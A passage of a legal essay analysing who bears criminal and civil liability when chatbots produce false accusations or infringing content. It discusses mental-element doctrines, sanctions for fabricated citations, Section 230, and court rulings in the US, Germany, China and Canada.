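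Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. These laws rule out the "liability shield" that worried the Law Commission, and they would be an obstacle to Hallevy's direct liability. But they don't make any human guilty, so if no person meets the conditions for a crime, the state has no defendant.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, limits the defences available in civil cases. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused it autonomously. If Shambaugh sued the anonymous user under Californian law, the user could not avoid liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The user could still argue that the article was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, because AB 316 expressly allows such arguments.

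AB 316 does not apply to criminal cases, and extending it to them would probably change little. A defendant who says "I had no idea it would write that" is denying that he had the mental element of the offence rather than really blaming the machine.

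## Whether the user knew or could foresee what the system would produce

Whether a user can argue in defence that he had no idea what the system would write depends on how the text reached the public. Suppose a man has a chatbot write a profile of a named local councillor, and it falsely says she took a bribe from a builder. The profile ends up on his town's community page. In the four versions of this story below, her neighbours read the same words and she suffers the same harm, but the man's state of mind differs.

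Real offences differ in many ways, so it is easier to imagine four that all forbid publishing a false accusation of crime and differ only in the mental element.

| What the man does | Intent required | Knowledge required | Recklessness required | Negligence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the lie | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Asks for a fair profile, reads the claim, doubts it, posts it | Not guilty | Guilty only if he thought it very probably false | Guilty | Guilty |
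| Asks for a fair profile and posts it unread | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless wilfully blind | Guilty only if he had the risk in mind | Probably guilty |
| Sets up a program that writes and posts profiles by itself | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless wilfully blind | Guilty only if he knew it might do this | Probably guilty |

The man who asked for the lie is guilty even if the model supplied the builder's name and the size of the bribe. The man who doubted the claim wanted the truth, so he didn't intend to mislead anyone. But he saw the risk, and a quick search would have taken very little effort compared with the harm the accusation could do her.

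How culpable someone is for posting a chatbot's text unread depends on what they knew about chatbots. A user who has only asked for recipes and has never heard that chatbot output can be fabricated is negligent at most. The same act is probably reckless if the user found a fabricated scandal in that chatbot's output a week earlier.

The man with the program never decides to publish this particular text, so a court would have to ask what he knew when he switched it on and on each later day he left it running. He would find it much harder to plead ignorance after the first complaint, as would whoever ran the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

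Real offences may be narrower. England abolished criminal libel in 2010. Its nearest replacement, section 179 of the Online Safety Act 2023, applies to someone who sends a message he knows is false, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a person likely to see it. Three of the four men would probably not be guilty of that offence. The fourth, who asked for the lie, might not be guilty either if he only wanted the councillor to lose her seat.

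The councillor's civil claim depends heavily on where she sues. In England she would have to show serious harm to her reputation, but not that the man knew the accusation was false or was careless about it. He would then need a defence, such as a reasonable belief that publishing was in the public interest, which is hard to claim for a text he never read. All four men would probably lose. In the United States, a public official has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The man who asked for the lie would lose there, and so would the doubter if his doubts were serious, but the other two would probably win. (She might also sue the chatbot's provider, which raises separate questions about who published what.)

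### Recklessness in speech crimes

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered how much awareness a speech crime requires. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Colorado convicted him under a test based on how a reasonable person would take the messages, regardless of what he understood. Middle Tennessee State University's *Counterman v. Colorado* reports that the Court ruled 7–2 that meeting this test was not enough. Justice Elena Kagan held that the state must prove at least recklessness, meaning that Counterman was aware of a substantial risk that people would take his messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway.

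According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, Kagan required some awareness because of the risk of self-censorship, which had also concerned the Court in *Smith v. California*. She did not require more than recklessness because, according to Faegre Drinker (2023), the Court thought that requiring purpose or knowledge would make threats too hard to prosecute while adding little protection for lawful speech.

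Suppose the chatbot had added a threat to burn down the councillor's house, and the man had posted the text without reading it. Under Colorado's old test, a jury could have convicted him because a reasonable reader would have been frightened. After *Counterman*, the prosecution must show he was aware of the risk that others would take the post as a threat, which is difficult if he didn't know the threat was there.

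*Counterman* concerns how an audience will understand a message, not whether the message is true. The civil case *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) is a better guide for false accusations, and its facts are very similar to those of the councillor's case. A candidate for office in Louisiana went on television and read out a union member's false claim that money had passed between a union leader and a deputy sheriff. The candidate had done little to check the claim. The Supreme Court held that this was not reckless, because the speaker must have had serious doubts about the truth, and failing to investigate is not enough by itself.

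The Court added that a speaker can't defend himself by claiming good faith if he had obvious reasons to distrust his source, as when a story rests entirely on an unverified anonymous phone call. A chatbot is a bit like that caller, because the man has no reliable way of finding out where its claim about the bribe came from. But he may also have used it every day for a year and found it nearly always right, so a jury could reasonably decide either way on whether he had obvious reasons to distrust it.

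### Wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a prosecutor can prove knowledge by showing that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts. Without this doctrine, people could escape punishment by choosing not to find out.

The leading American case on deliberately avoiding knowledge is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It then asked a lawyer whether its fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy. The Supreme Court held that this counted as knowing about SEB's patent. According to the official summary on FindLaw, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court meant this test to be stricter than recklessness.

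*Global-Tech* was a civil patent dispute, but Rantanen (2011) notes that the Court took the idea of wilful blindness from criminal law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the decision might apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, rejecting the view that wilful blindness is the same as knowledge. His objection is reasonable, since the doctrine allows courts to convict people of crimes that require knowledge when they deliberately avoided gaining it.

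Suppose the profile opens with "A career built on corruption", and the man stops reading so that he can later say he never saw the rest. He probably meets both requirements. If he stops because his bus has arrived, he doesn't meet the second.

A user who thinks the bribery claim is very probably false but doesn't check it is a harder case. Under the Model Penal Code's rule on high probability, he counts as knowing that it is false. Under *Global-Tech* he may not count as knowing, because failing to check is hardly a deliberate action to avoid the truth. He would then be guilty only of an offence for which recklessness is enough.

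### Whether everyone now knows that chatbots invent things

Knowing that a text may be false is different from knowing that it is false. A prosecutor might argue that anyone who posts unchecked chatbot output knows it may be false, because everybody has heard that chatbots make things up. That is true, but it does not show that the user knew the text was false.

How much reason a user has to doubt a chatbot's output can depend heavily on whether he has read it. Suppose a chatbot writes profiles of 1,000 local politicians, and ten of the profiles mention bribery. Four of those ten politicians took bribes, and the model made up the other six accusations. A man who knows these figures and posts one of the profiles without reading it runs a 0.6% risk of spreading an invented bribery accusation. If he reads the profile and finds a bribery claim, the chance that the claim is false is 60%. His general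 knowledge about chatbots hasn't changed, but it now gives him a strong reason to doubt a particular sentence.

This awkwardly puts a man who reads before posting in more legal danger than one who doesn't. The doctrine of wilful blindness corrects this only for people who avoid reading on purpose. Recklessness may correct more of it, because whether a risk is too high depends partly on the possible harm and the reason for taking the risk. A 0.6% chance of calling an innocent woman a criminal may well be too high if the only benefit is saving two minutes. The man who reads can also protect himself completely by deleting the sentence.

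If the program automatically publishes one profile a day at the same error rate, the chance that it will invent at least one bribery accusation within a year is about 89%. Like a provider that has tested its model, a man who knows the error rate can be fairly sure that he will defame somebody, but he can't tell whom. An offence of knowingly publishing a false statement about a person would probably not cover him. Recklessness fits much better, provided the court considers the risk of the whole scheme and not just of a single post. Just Security makes the related point that the criminal liability of technology creators may depend on whether the specific harm was predictable.

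### How courts treat a failure to check

In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a user who had published AI-generated videos about a livestreaming host who had died. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the videos falsely claimed that the host relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been pressured to stream 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) reports that the user argued in defense that AI had made the videos. The court rejected this defense and held that people must verify AI output before publishing it. The user had also failed to cite sources or to label the videos as AI-generated, as Chinese rules have required since September 2025. The court ordered the user to apologize and pay compensation.

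This is a civil ruling, and the duty it describes concerns what users do, so a user who sincerely trusted the video could still breach that duty. Chinese criminal law requires more for a conviction. Under a 2013 interpretation by the country's highest court and its chief prosecutors, a person who spreads a defamatory story online that someone else made up is guilty of criminal defamation only if he knows it is made up.

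Most of the evidence on failure to check AI output comes from people who filed invented court decisions, because judges can look up the citations and already have powers to punish whoever filed them. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) writes that he knew of only two or three British cases in February 2025. His collection reached 100 entries in October 2026, although he warns that AI use is only suspected in some of them. In about 64% of the entries, the person responsible had no lawyer or was a lawyer acting for themselves. In the United States, the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases in the first three months of 2026.

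The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which held that lawyers who rely on AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, even if someone else did the research. A careless lawyer may have to pay the other side's costs and answer to a regulator, but negligence is not enough for contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. A lawyer who deliberately files false material to interfere with justice commits the crime of perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

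Abid Hussain, a solicitor, relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools and search engines. Of the 45 citations that he and his client put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One supposed decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. Sharp and Johnson took this as a sign that he had not meant to deceive the court, because nobody trying to fool that judge would have cited it. They called his failure to check the research "lamentable" and referred him to his regulator, but found no basis for contempt proceedings.

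Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, cited five non-existent cases in a housing dispute and denied using AI to find them. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and lied about it in her witness statement, and that both would be contempt. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and there were questions about her supervision, but warned other lawyers not to treat the decision as a precedent. Another judge had already ordered Forey and the law centre that hired her to pay £2,000 each.

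Later tribunals have been harsher, at least with lawyers. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal in England struck off Abhishek Kumar, who had used AI to write his defence to an earlier charge over his criminal conviction for illegally employing a client. When the regulator pointed out false citations, he also used AI to draft his reply, which contained more. Kumar said he lacked the expertise to check the output. The tribunal said it would have struck him off for the AI material alone (Rose, 2026, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it, because her submissions repeatedly cited cases and paragraphs that did not exist. She admitted that she had not checked all of them properly (Scottish Legal News, *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years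 over AI-generated citations*).

Neither of those sanctions is a criminal penalty. Professional discipline exists partly to protect clients and courts from incompetent lawyers, so a tribunal can end a lawyer's career without deciding that the lawyer lied. Contempt findings are less common. In February 2026 a federal judge in Ohio found two lawyers in contempt and imposed $7,500 in sanctions for what Mealey's *Judge Says AI Conduct Led To ‘Most Egregious’ Rule Violations Ever Seen* (2026) describes as repeated violations. In May a London judge refused to consider contempt proceedings after a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons used AI that generated made-up law in letters to the court (Beaver, *Pinsent Masons Self-Reports To SRA Over Lawyer's Use Of AI*, 2026).

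People without lawyers may receive light penalties even when they know the AI's output is false. A Quebec man representing himself in a dispute with his ex-wife filed citations to four cases that ChatGPT had invented, even though a lawyer had told him they did not exist. In August 2026 the province's Court of Appeal ordered him to pay his ex-wife $1,000, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026). His state of mind seems to have been more culpable than Hussain's, so these sanctions are a poor guide to how blameworthy a criminal court would find each person.

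A case in Toronto may show whether filing unchecked citations can itself be a crime. A lawyer with 30 years' experience used ChatGPT to write a court document that cited four cases, three of them invented. She told the judge she had not used ChatGPT, and later blamed a law student who did not exist (Thiele, 2026, *Lawyer receives 6-month suspension for misuse of artificial intelligence*). The tribunal that suspended her in July 2026 accepted that she had not knowingly relied on fake cases when she first appeared in court. She said she had not known that chatbots invent things until the judge questioned her (Law Gazette).

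She also faces criminal contempt proceedings. When she was suspended, a hearing was due later in 2026. According to Law Times' *Toronto lawyer faces criminal contempt proceedings after admitting to misleading court*, the prosecution argues that she first committed contempt by filing and using the invented cases, before she lied about them. The lies should be much easier to punish, since she has admitted them and knew the truth when she told them. But if the court also convicts her for the filing, while accepting that she trusted ChatGPT at the time, it will come very close to making carelessness a crime.

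### Whether a duty to check makes carelessness a crime

The English judges in *Ayinde* evidently thought that a duty to check could exist without this effect. Hussain's barrister conceded that his conduct "could not be worse", but the court still did not treat it as a possible contempt. On this view, the duty determines who pays costs and who loses a licence, but in a criminal case it is only evidence of what the lawyer believed. A lawyer who has sat through three training sessions on invented citations will struggle to persuade anyone that he honestly believed a case he never looked up was real.

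The distinction may be harder to maintain with ordinary users. The main chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes, so a prosecutor can always say that the user was warned. If that is enough to prove recklessness, nearly every careless user would count as reckless, even though no legislature has decided to punish carelessness. The English test for contempt carries a similar risk, because someone who copies a paragraph without thinking may have no belief about whether it is true, and a strict judge could treat that as the lack of an honest belief. Kagan's worry about lawful speech also applies, because people who could go to prison for an unchecked sentence may decide not to write about their local council.

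Punishing carelessness may still be justified. Checking an accusation takes a few minutes, while the councillor may spend years trying to repair their reputation. Many countries already punish careless driving, and drivers have adapted to those laws.

German law comes fairly close to doing this for defamation. Section 187 of the Criminal Code punishes people who spread a damaging claim about someone that they know is false. Section 186 punishes people who spread a damaging factual claim about someone that cannot be proved true, even if they believed it. People pursuing a legitimate interest have a defence, but courts generally expect them to have checked the claim as carefully as they reasonably could. The man who read the bribery claim and posted it without checking could therefore be guilty even if he had no doubts. The man who posted it unread has a better defence, because a conviction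 requires that he at least accepted that the text might contain such a claim. An American state could not copy section 186 for criticism of officials, because the Constitution requires at least recklessness.

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes seems too weak to prove recklessness by itself, because people see it under thousands of correct answers. A surprising accusation against a named person or an unanswered complaint is much better evidence. If a legislature also wants to punish people who simply didn't check, a separate offence with a lower maximum sentence would be fairer. In Germany, the ordinary maximum for public defamation is two years under section 186 and five under section 187, which covers deliberate lies, so a court can convict a careless person under the lesser offence.

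## Who counts as the maker and the publisher of AI output

The man who posted the unchecked accusation against the councillor published it. But the chatbot had already shown it to him, and in defamation law one reader other than the victim is normally enough for publication. That would be true even if he had deleted the profile instead of posting it. He could hardly have published the false claim to himself, so the remaining candidate for publisher is the company whose system wrote it.

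Applying the rule that the author or publisher is responsible requires knowing who the author and publisher are. xAI and the people suing it could both accept the rule and still disagree about who is responsible, because xAI regards its users as the authors, while the plaintiffs regard xAI as an author.

Criminal courts have rarely had to decide who counts as the maker or publisher of AI output. James Strahler, for example, chose his victims, obtained the images and sent them to other people, so he was guilty whether or not an AI provider had also made them. Most answers so far come from civil courts, which have usually considered the question for a narrower purpose, such as deciding whether a company has immunity or must take down a post.

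### Whose content Section 230 protects

The central sentence of Section 230, which Reason quotes in full, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a woman defames her neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue her but not Meta. The word "another" is difficult for AI companies because Section 230 doesn't protect a service from liability for its own words.

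In U.S. law, *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. One statement can therefore have two content providers, so an AI company could lose its protection even if the user contributed more than it did. But read literally, "in part" would leave very little protection for anyone, because even a website that corrects a spelling mistake has contributed in part.

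The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dealt with this problem in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Two housing groups said this was unlawful discrimination. The court held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". The compulsory questions met that test. An open box for additional comments did not, even when people wrote something discriminatory in it, because the site had not encouraged them to. (Roommates.com won in the end, because the same court decided in 2012 that the housing law does not cover the choice of a flatmate.)

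One of the court's examples fits AI well. An editor who shortens a user's message or corrects its spelling keeps the protection, but loses it by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, because the deletion makes the message defamatory.

Under this test, the result would depend on where the false claim came from. If a chatbot accurately summarises a newspaper article that falsely accuses the councillor, the falsehood came from the newspaper, and the provider has quite a good claim to protection. If the man asked for a fair profile and the model invented the bribe, nobody else supplied the unlawful part. The case is harder if the man asked for the lie, because he supplied the accusation but the model may have made it more believable by adding a builder's name and a sum of money.

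### The argument over AI output

People who think Section 230 covers AI point out that it also protects makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes a chatbot summarising web pages. They can also argue that the model learned its words from other people's writing and that the user chose the subject. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer in Oklahoma, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending the protection as far as possible, and that some had already excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". A practical argument, similar to the one in *Smith v. California*, is that a company liable for any sentence its model writes may stop the model from discussing real people at all.

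At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch was sceptical that Section 230 protects AI output, because AI writes poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or digesting what others have written (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*). Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the defence that a chatbot draws on other people's writing in its training data should fail if the false claim existed nowhere before the chatbot published it. Krista Baughman, who wrote the article, represents a man who is suing Google, so she has an interest in the answer. But she relies on a good observation by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh that people also build their sentences from words and patterns they have met before, and this doesn't excuse them when they defame someone. Volokh and Bambauer say in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated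 content. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the law as members of the House of Representatives, have said much the same.

The sceptics seem right about invented facts, but their argument is weaker for a faithful summary. Section 230 probably doesn't apply in the same way to everything a chatbot writes.

The rulings of 2026 are consistent with that. In March a federal court in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta*, because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of advertisements on Facebook. The plaintiffs lost in June anyway, because federal securities law pre-empted their claims (Goldman 2026, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Meta's defence succeeded in *Suddeth*, also decided in March, because the plaintiffs had complained about how its algorithms spread material, not about who wrote it. Crowell & Moring's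 *The Pipe, Not the Posts* adds a 2024 decision, *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which the same California court found that a website does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. Moderation differs from writing because a post keeps its original author when AI sorts or removes it, while text that AI writes has no other obvious author.

Two lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) conclude that courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a company asks them to dismiss a case at the start. At that stage judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so these rulings don't establish what Meta's software wrote. Congress could settle the matter, but when Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies immunity for their systems' output, Senator Ted Cruz objected and the Senate did not pass it. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in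 *Section 230*, an overview for Congress, think that even if Congress repealed the statute entirely, the First Amendment would still block some claims over hosting other people's speech, though probably fewer than the statute does.

### The exception for federal crimes

This debate does not affect federal prosecutions. Under the heading "No effect on criminal law", *Section 230* preserves the enforcement of federal criminal statutes and lists some of them, including the chapters on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. It also lists section 223 of Title 47, where Congress later put the Take It Down Act's offence of publishing a digital forgery. An AI company charged under section 223 could not use Section 230 as a defence.

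State prosecutors have no such general exception. Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, and courts have applied this to criminal laws too. In 2016 a California judge relied on it to dismiss pimping charges against the people who ran Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex. Congress responded in 2018 with an exception, but only for some state prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution. Since the states prosecute most crime in the United States, a criminal case could depend on who provided the content. If Florida charged a company over its chatbot's words, for example, the company could argue that the user had provided them.

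Courts have also mostly held that the exception covers prosecutions but not private lawsuits based on criminal statutes, so the Tennessee teenagers suing xAI may still have to overcome a Section 230 defence on some of their claims. Even when Section 230 doesn't block a prosecution, the prosecutor still has to prove every element of an offence.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Walters v OpenAI, the best-known American ruling on defamation by a chatbot, was not based on Section 230. Mark Walters hosts a radio programme about gun rights. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that both men had ties to. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that, after several unsuccessful attempts, ChatGPT gave Riehl a fictitious summary that accused Walters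 of embezzlement. Riehl was suspicious from the start, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 the court gave judgment for the company without a trial, for three separate reasons.

- Nobody in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before, he had read OpenAI's warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes that he admitted he had not believed it.
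- Walters could not show fault. He had no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove knowledge or recklessness, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company had made great efforts to reduce such errors.
- He admitted that he had suffered no loss. He also could not get punitive damages, partly because he had never asked for a retraction.

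Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT was itself negligent, because OpenAI knew the chatbot would invent things. The court replied that under such a rule no company could run a language model, however careful it was. That is partly persuasive, since newspapers also know they will sometimes print mistakes. But a newspaper can correct a mistake once somebody points it out, and Walters had not given OpenAI that chance.

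OpenAI's victory does little to support the view that only users are authors. None of the court's three reasons was that Riehl had written the accusation or that OpenAI had not published it. The court even considered what "a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position" would have done. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the claim was so weak that the case offers other courts limited guidance. He also points out that if warnings alone can defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind cannot succeed. Riehl, however, had read the warnings and taken them seriously. An employer new to chatbots who used one to look up Walters before offering him a job might well have believed the story.

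### The suits against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it lost customers who believed a false story in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with search results. According to its complaint, Google told people that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices, and cited several web pages, none of which contained that claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of the accusation, even though Wolf River's chief executive said it was untrue. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

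These are Wolf River's own figures. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes the claim as much stronger than earlier ones, because the company does not seem to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. Wolf River sued in state court in Ramsey County (Wolf River Electric's *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025)). Google moved the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline. No ruling on liability has been reported since.

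Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has got further. He complains of 22 statements that Google's AI products made about him between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of raping a minor, had shot a man in the leg and had been involved in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google doesn't claim that any of them is true. Starbuck first complained publicly in 2023 about an earlier Google chatbot, and he says he wrote to Google's legal department twice in the weeks before the first of the 22 statements.

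In July 2026 Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The decision deals mainly with whether Google published the statements at issue to anyone and whether it knew they were false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

Google disputed publication, arguing that Starbuck had not said who received the statements. Adams found his account sufficient for now. Two people had asked him about accusations they had seen in Google's products, and he says his children and colleagues saw such statements too. He also alleges that Google's AI produced a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not rely on this output while claiming that its AI habitually gives false information. Adams replied that in Delaware a claim only has to be possible at this stage, and that this output could be true.

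Starbuck argued knowledge in a similar way, alleging that the AI had confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, highlights this theory, which Adams called sensational but would not reject before seeing any evidence. It is probably the weakest part of Starbuck's case, because a language model normally can't inspect its makers' motives or count its past conversations, and an exact figure like 2,843,917 is the kind of detail that models invent. His letters to the legal department are much better evidence. If they identified the accusations and reached someone who could have stopped them, Google's position would be quite different from OpenAI's in *Walters*, where there was no evidence that anyone could have known the output would probably be false.

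Adams distinguished *Walters* partly on that ground and partly because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence. She also noted that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement. Google may still win by relying on its warnings to users, but Adams had no evidence of their wording or of who had seen them.

She did not decide who the speaker is when a chatbot writes something. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not argue that its users were the authors. Less than two weeks before the ruling, Delaware officials proposed a new type of company for businesses that AI runs autonomously, according to Claims Journal (2026). Such a company would be a legal person, so a court could treat it as a publisher, which it cannot do with a chatbot.

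### The German rulings

German courts have been more direct. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that much of its money came from the federal government. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that Campact obtained a temporary injunction ordering xAI to stop claiming that taxpayers financed the association. xAI could have to pay up to €250,000 each time it disobeyed.

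The Hamburg court held in September that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. In its view, X users would not discount Grok's statements for that reason, and might even give them extra weight, since Grok described its answers as based on facts. The court held that xAI had to answer for what appeared on the account because it ran the account, and that by presenting the statements there it had at the very least made them its own (LG Hamburg (2025)). German courts use this idea of adoption when somebody outwardly takes responsibility for another's words. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), published the following March, describes a Hamburg ruling on a Grok claim that closely resembles this one.

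The Hamburg judges issued a quick order without a hearing, and xAI submitted nothing to show that the claim about Campact was true. A Munich judgment from May 2026 contains far more reasoning. Two publishing companies complained that Google's AI Overviews had accused them of fraud and of trapping customers in subscriptions, apparently by confusing them with unrelated firms. One overview began with "yes" in response to a search that combined a company's name with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested.

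Google argued that it was only a search engine showing other people's information, and that German courts hold search engines responsible only once they know of an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) rejected the comparison because the overview had arranged the material under its own headings, offered its own advice, and made connections that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence how the AI worked, so the statements were Google's own. The judges added that otherwise the publishers might have no effective remedy against anyone, since they could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusations.

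Google also said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if the reader could have disproved it through further research. They added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every source. Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW that Google planned to appeal.

The Hamburg and Munich courts used slightly different tests. The Hamburg court emphasised that the post appeared publicly on an account that xAI ran, so its reasoning would not necessarily cover a private conversation. The Munich court emphasised that Google controlled the system and that the system had produced something new. That reasoning could apply to nearly anything a chatbot writes.

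### Why Georgia and Hamburg disagreed

The German and American cases differ mainly in what the claimants wanted. Walters asked the Georgia court for money and had to prove fault. Campact asked for an order to stop, which, as the Munich judges explain, German law allows against a person who causes the interference even if that person did nothing wrong. The Georgia court never said that the AI company wasn't the author.

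The two courts also considered different readers. The Georgia court considered only Riehl, who knew the subject and didn't believe the story, while the Hamburg court asked what an average X user would understand from a public post. ChatGPT had displayed warnings to Riehl that it made mistakes, whereas Grok was advertised as relying on facts.

The burden of proof also helped Campact. Because the claim damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to produce evidence that it was true. xAI produced none, so the court treated the claim as false. Walters had no trouble with falsity in Georgia, because nobody argued that he was an embezzler. If Campact had sued for damages there, it would have had to prove at least negligence, which a claimant might find as difficult as Walters did.

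### Copyright as another test

In defamation cases, the user often did not know what the chatbot would say. Copyright cases are a useful comparison because the user usually asked for the protected work by name, which gives the company a better argument that the user made the copy.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT reproduced them almost word for word when users asked for them. OpenAI argued that its models store only parameters, not songs, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. In November 2025 the Munich court, with different judges from those in the Google case, decided mostly in GEMA's favour. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics, since such long texts could not have reappeared by chance. It held OpenAI responsible for the output because OpenAI had chosen the training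 data and built and operated the models, while the prompts were too simple to determine the wording. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

A user who typed out the whole song and asked for a corrected copy would be in a different position, because he would have supplied the protected words himself. Three Chinese cases about cartoon characters suggest that this difference also matters outside Germany.

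In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court considered a website that made pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, when users asked for him by name. The court held the website's operator liable for copying and adapting the character, although the operator used another company's model and had not trained it. The operator had no system for complaints, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. The court ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan and to stop the service from producing such pictures. The court refused to order the operator to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had never controlled that data.

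The users of a different service, in Hangzhou, did much more. They uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model to draw a particular character. Other people could then use the LoRA. A court there treated the users as the direct infringers and the platform as having helped them. The platform still had to pay 30,000 yuan because Ultraman is famous, the infringement was easy to notice and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. An appeal court upheld the decision at the end of 2024.

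In the Medusa case, in Shanghai, a user also trained add-ons of this kind, using pictures of a character from the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. The court held the user liable but not the platform, which it found had met its duty of care.

The court treated the service as the maker when the user supplied only a name, but courts treated users as the makers when they supplied the pictures and trained the add-on. In those cases, whether the platform was also liable depended on how carefully it had acted. This pattern is sensible, though it comes from a few local courts, and Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's rulings as English courts do.

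Copyright ownership of a picture is a separate question from criminal responsibility for it. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control over an AI-generated work to make them its authors. A man who types "undress her" may therefore have no copyright in the picture, but it would be absurd to accept that as a defence to a criminal charge. The Office was deciding who deserves a legal reward for creative work, and criminal responsibility does not depend on creativity.

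### A company and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows that some civil tribunals give little weight to who wrote the words. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada argued that he should have read the page, and Google later made a similar argument in Munich. The tribunal found that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

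The tribunal held Air Canada responsible because it had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions and had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate. It did not ask who had built the chatbot or how it worked. The courts in Hamburg and Guangzhou also held the company that offered the output to the public responsible, although the Guangzhou company had not built the model. This helps victims, who can see whose website they are using but often can't find out whose model it runs on.

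### Which tests could carry over to criminal law

How much the user supplied is probably the factor that carries over best to criminal law, but a criminal court would have to use it differently, as evidence of what the user meant. Detailed instructions are good evidence that the user intended the result, but a short request can be just as incriminating. The people who asked ChatGPT for a song and those who asked Grok to undress a stranger both typed only a few words, but the second request expresses a complete plan to wrong a particular person.

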